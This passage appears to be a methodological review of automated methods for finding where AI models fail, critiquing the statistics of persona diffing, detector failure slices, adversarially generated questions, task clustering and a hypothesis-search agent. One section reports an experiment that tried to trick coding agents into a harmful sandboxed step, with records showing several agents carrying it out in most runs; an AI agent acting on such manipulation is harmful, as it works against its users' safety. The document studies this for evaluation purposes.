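To see whether this method recovers a known difference, Pope and colleagues told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a persona, such as a Hindu or somebody who wants power. They planted 36 personas, ran each four times, and looked at hypotheses from 35 groups of prompts about other subjects. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups produced a hypothesis that passed the test. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the planted persona, and on average 65 per cent of the groups produced a hypothesis that named it. That rate varied from 88 per cent for a wish to influence the world to 10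 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a role the model may have tended to refuse.

About a third of the hypotheses that passed therefore did not name the persona. They still distinguished the two versions well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. This may be partly because the planted instruction always made the changed copy speak as a person with its own opinions, while the original received no such instruction. A description like "Model 1 speaks as a neutral AI and Model 2 does not" could then pass with almost any persona. Giving the original the same instruction with an unremarkable persona would remove this difference.

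The 65 per cent figure is approximate, because another language model graded whether each hypothesis named the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with one human rater 83 per cent of the time and with the other 77 per cent of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time.

The team then studied three real changes. After Llama 3.1 was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 108 of 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed. After ten edits to individual facts in Llama 3, 41 passed. The edited model kept mentioning Albania and the Soviet Union, and one edit had given Tirana, the Albanian capital, as someone's last home. For a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 passed, which is some evidence that the pipeline does not find differences everywhere. But about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete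 sentences from Wikipedia.

According to one of these, the forgetful model "often leaves answers incomplete or supplies generic or incorrect responses". That sounds like a serious fault, but the average AUC of the hypotheses that passed was only 0.59, not far above guessing, and the highest was 0.644. The smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

0.5 + *z* / √(3*N*)

where *N* is the number of scores and *z* is 1.645 for a single one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With 400 scores, an AUC of 0.55 is enough, so "validated" says little about the size of a difference.

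The choice of checker matters too. Pope and colleagues reran the pipeline with two other models in that role. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed per set of prompts:

| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

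All three checkers put the changes in the same order, but the count for subtle changes depends heavily on which one does the checking.

The p-values on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, are also too small because the test treats related answers as independent. The pipeline divided the questions into 15 groups of about 54, so the 400 scores per hypothesis for the forgetful model came from repeated answers to a few dozen questions.

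Because the two versions differ only in the change under study, any real difference between them is an effect of that change. The test doesn't show which part of a long description is right, and Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis may not be causally accurate in every clause. The test also supports none of the three claims about errors. To test a location claim, one could instead compare the questions a single model got right with those it got wrong, and have the checker predict failures from the description and the question alone. If the checker saw the answers, it could spot mistakes without using the description.

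### Hypotheses written before anyone looks at the errors

*GH-ESD*, first posted as SliceLens, finds failures of object detectors and can propose hypotheses without seeing any. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a short description of the task and lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". It also writes hypotheses from captions of a sample of the images. A smaller model that handles both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL, then checks whether each region of an image fits each hypothesis. The matching score is

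*c* = e^(*z*_yes) / (e^(*z*_yes) + e^(*z*_no))

where *z*_yes and *z*_no are the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no".

The method sorts the regions that score above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a straight line to the matching scores and errors in each window. It keeps a hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently with the score.

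A slope of 0.2 is easy to reach by chance in a small window, and the method accepts windows with as few as five regions. Suppose the five scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the detector errs on one region. The slope is 2 if that region has the highest score and 1 if it has the second highest, so a randomly placed error would give a passing slope two times in five. Taking the steepest of many windows makes a false alarm even more likely. In the paper, a rank correlation with a significance test did about as well (an F-score of 0.78, compared with 0.77) and held up under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which makes it the safer choice.

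Three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 21 failure slices for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling examples of these and of 21 more slices for segmentation. Of the ten regions that best matched each slice, 73 per cent on average belonged to it, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2, which combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded". The method covered 90 per cent of the known slices with 102 hypotheses, 74 per cent of which were relevant to a known slice. HiBug2 covered 71 per cent with 3,666 tag combinations, 36 per cent of which were relevant.

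The second comparison may favour *GH-ESD*, since Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote its hypotheses and judged which ones were relevant. The researchers also replaced every error outside the known slices with the right answer, which removed many of the stray errors that could mislead a method in practice.

Hypotheses written from the task description alone did much better than those written from captions, with 62 per cent of the top ten regions correct compared with 21 per cent. Because the task-description hypotheses were not based on the existing errors, they can also be tested on those errors without circularity, although testing many of them still requires a correction.

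For missed objects, the method examines every labelled object, including those the detector found, so its check can support a location claim. Its evidence about false alarms is weaker. One accepted hypothesis was that the detector mistakes dumpsters for trucks. But the analysis contains only labelled objects and the detector's mistakes, so it includes a dumpster only if the detector took it for something else. The result shows that some false alarms are dumpsters, but measuring how often a dumpster causes one would require labelling the dumpsters the detector correctly ignored.

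The paper also reports improving a bicycle detector by giving extra weight to training images in which a person partly hides the bicycle. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training. This score covers all bicycles, so it does not show whether the detector improved on the partly hidden ones.

### Questions written to make a model fail

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, have a language model write new questions and steer them towards a target model's weaknesses. The search starts from questions in five public tests. One kind of step moves to a new topic, and the other makes a small variation on an existing question. GPT-5.2 writes each question and can run code or search the web to establish the right answer. At each stage, the search follows the branch *v* with the highest value of

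*p̂*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

where *p̂*(*v*) is the share of questions from that branch that the target got wrong, *N*(*v*) is how often the search has used it, *N*(*u*) is the same count for the branch above it, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours branches that produce failures, and the second favours neglected ones.

The tool then clusters the failures by the question and a description of what went wrong. To name a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures, some failures near the cluster's edge, and the most similar questions that the target model got right. The correctly answered questions help it see where the failure stops, which errors alone cannot show.

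Across 12 target models, error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31 to 90 per cent. These rates do not estimate performance in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find questions that a model gets wrong. In the five models for which the paper gives a figure, between 32 and 51 per cent of failures did not fit any cluster.

Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86). Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their failures were more diverse, but more failures also give the algorithm more points to cluster. On 500 questions each, Llama 3.1 8B had about 400 failures in 19 clusters, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 209 in 10. Both had about 4.8 clusters per 100 failures, so Llama's failures were not clearly more varied.

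Human reviewers found that 94 per cent of the generated questions had a correct reference answer. The other 6 per cent can account for a much larger share of a target model's recorded failures. Suppose the target has a true error rate of 30 per cent, and 64 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. It would be marked wrong on nearly all of those 64 questions and on about 281 of the other 936, so almost a fifth of its recorded failures would come from wrong reference answers. If GPT-5.2 repeats the same mistake in many reference answers, the resulting false failures could form a cluster that looks like a weakness of the target.

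The reviewers also rated the cluster descriptions as faithful, at 4.3 on what appears to be a five-point scale. As in the Johnson study, a description can fit the failures that suggested it without predicting new ones. Because the clusters contain only failures, they have no error rate. They supply hypotheses but do not yet support any of the three claims. The generator makes it easy to test a location claim. An investigator can write a membership rule, have the generator write new questions that fit it and matched ones that do not, and keep every valid question regardless of how the target answers.

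### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them, with only a small weight on what the tasks are about. In the main experiment, 18 models attempted 2,664 tasks from six public tests. The 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed formed 25 clusters.

To check whether the clusters were real, Saban shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times and recalculated the silhouette score each time. The original score in this run was 0.140, while the shuffled scores averaged −0.085 and none reached the original. However, Saban reused the original cluster labels for every shuffle. The algorithm had fitted those labels to the real results, so they would fit shuffled results worse even if the tasks varied smoothly and formed no distinct groups. A fair test would cluster each shuffled dataset again, which Saban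 avoided because of the computation required.

Missing results raise a further doubt. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the tests, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which supplied more than half of all entries. Tasks with the same gaps look alike just from sharing these averages, and shuffling destroys this similarity too.

Some of the clusters probably reflect faulty grading. All four leading models failed the same 836 tasks, and 809 of these came from just two tests, MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and MBPP, which covers mostly basic Python problems. In the business governance cluster, GPT-5.4 failed 96 per cent of the tasks, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7 per cent. Llama's results came from a public leaderboard, whereas Saban ran and scored GPT-5.4 separately. A difference in scoring is a more likely explanation than a gap in GPT-5.4's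 knowledge of business.

In a better test of the clusters' usefulness, Saban left out one model at a time and rebuilt the clusters from the other 17. Saban then gave the left-out model 50 tasks spread over the clusters and used the results to rank its weaknesses. Agreement with the model's full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship), was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread evenly over the six tests. With 100 tasks, using the clusters was no longer better than spreading tasks evenly over the tests.

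In a related test, the results of the most similar other model predicted which clusters the left-out model would mostly fail, with an AUC of 0.88. The left-out model's own answers were not used to form the clusters, so this result can support a claim about where that model fails.

A model's results on a cluster of tasks don't support a claim about the skill named in the cluster's label. GPT-5.4 wrote each label from the five tasks nearest the cluster's centre. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7 per cent of sampled tasks fitted their label. The share was 93 per cent for arithmetic clusters but 30 per cent for parts of the largest cluster. A claim that the model is weak at abstract algebra, for example, would need a separate test on tasks that fit that description.

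### When the judge is wrong

Saban also found a case in which a language-model judge was almost completely wrong. The experiment was an attempt to trick coding agents into carrying out a harmful step inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The judge read a transcript of each run and decided whether the agent had carried out the step, and network records showed whether it actually had.

| Type of attempt | Agent | Success according to the judge | Success according to the records |
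|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| First | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| First | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| Second | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| Second | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |
| Second | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 98% |

In the first type, the agents had only written out what they would do, and the judge counted this as doing it. In the second, the records showed the step in nine of Sonnet's 30 runs, and the judge missed all nine. A comparison based on the judge's verdicts would therefore have overstated how often Sonnet acted in the first type and understated it in the second.

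Fresh data do not protect against this, because the judge will make the same mistakes on the holdout set. Nor do the mistakes have to be dramatic to create a failure slice. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of both short and long answers. The judge catches every real error, but it also rejects 2 per cent of the correct short answers and 15 per cent of the correct long ones. The measured error rates are then

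short answers: 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 11.8 per cent

long answers: 10 + 0.15 × 90 = 23.5 per cent

The investigator would find a gap of nearly 12 points that comes entirely from the judge. With enough examples, this gap would pass any significance test. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand reveals the problem only if the sample includes answers from both inside and outside the slice. Where a program can check the result, for example by running the code, the program should replace the judge.

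### Spending a few human labels

A person can also guide the search by labelling a few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to identify which examples belong to a slice. The classifier learns from a small number of labels, then selects the examples it is least certain about for labelling. They simulated the person by using existing labels from a large set of online comments, which covered several slices.

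One slice consisted of comments tagged "disagree". The best classifier correctly identified whether a comment belonged to this slice 85.8 per cent of the time using 250 of the 12,504 available labels, and a simpler one reached 83.0 per cent using 1,000. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is, because if 80 per cent of the comments were outside it, a classifier that excluded every comment would be 80 per cent accurate. Slices defined by subject, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than those defined by a reaction.

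The experiment measured membership, not whether a toxicity model did worse on these comments, so it doesn't support any of the three claims by itself. But it offers a low-effort way to sort new examples for testing a location claim, as long as the person labels successes as well as failures.

### Planted hypotheses and what an agent missed

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) has a language-model agent do the whole search and scores its findings against known answers. The agent searches 15 synthetic tables, with 53 to 65 columns and one to ten million rows, that contain 351 planted causes of outcomes such as a customer leaving. None of these outcomes is a model error, but the task would be of the same kind if the outcome column recorded whether a model answered wrongly.

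The agent, HypAgent, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It proposes several columns that might matter and calculates for each column *T*

*s*(*T*) = Var(E[*Ỹ* | bin(*T*)]) / Var(*Ỹ*)

where *Ỹ* is the part of the outcome that it has not yet explained and bin(*T*) divides the column's values into groups. The result is the share of the remaining variation that *T* accounts for. The agent takes the best candidate, looks for conditions under which the effect changes, and adjusts for possible confounders. It then subtracts what the new hypothesis explains and starts again. Without the subtraction, duplicate hypotheses rose by 69 per cent. A similar step might have shortened JANUS's list of confirmed properties, most of which involved the same long chain of lookups.

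The evaluator has access to the simulated mechanism, but the agent does not. For each hypothesis, the evaluator changes the named variables in 60,000 simulated cases and measures the effect on the outcome. A hypothesis counts as correct only if its form, direction and conditions are right and its effect size is within 10 per cent of the true one. By this standard, 47 per cent of HypAgent's hypotheses were correct, and it recovered 51 per cent of the planted ones. Claude Code, a coding agent, had the highest combined score of the eight other methods, with 31 per cent of its hypotheses correct and 39 per cent of the planted ones recovered.

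HypAgent missed 172 planted hypotheses:

| Reason | Missed hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Right variable, wrong form of relationship | 87 |
| Variable never identified | 53 |
| Right variable, wrong effect size | 32 |

In 119 of these cases, the agent found a relevant variable but described its effect incorrectly. Someone investigating failure slices could likewise identify snow as relevant but miss that the detector fails only when snow covers more than half of the sign.

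The standard is so strict that a claim of 7 percentage points counts as wrong if the true effect is 6, so many of the rejected hypotheses may have named a real cause. But the planted effects may have been easier to guess than real ones, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed them and a model from the same family searched for them.

The evaluator's experiments can support causal claims only about the simulated world. With real data, an investigator has only HypAgent's analysis, which adjusts for recorded confounders and so provides at most some evidence for a feature claim. Every hypothesis the agent returned had passed that analysis, but more than half failed the evaluator's test.

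### What to require of an automated report

A reader should first check how many hypotheses the system tried, including those it dropped. Ten findings from 12 attempts are much more convincing than ten from 3,000. Each finding should also come with the exact rule for which examples belong to the slice, the prompt and model that applied the rule, and the error gap with a confidence interval.

One model should propose the hypotheses, a second should decide which examples fit them, and a third should mark the answers. The second model must not see the answers of the model under study. Separate models can still make the same mistakes, so the main findings should also hold up with another checker and in a random sample marked by people.

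The report should also include a run with nothing to find, such as one with shuffled errors. When comparing two models, the investigator can randomly split one model's answers into two groups and run the whole pipeline on them.

When a language model also writes the test questions, people should check a sample of its reference answers.

Finally, investigators should claim only what their tests support. In the geography example, a higher error rate on new questions would support the claim that GPT-5 errs more often when the colder city is further south. To say that climate distinguishes these errors, investigators would need to compare cities that are equally well known and equally far apart. To test whether climate causes the errors, they could invent pairs of cities, give their latitudes, and change only the climate described in the question. If GPT-5 then switched its answer to the colder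 city, the causal claim would have good support.
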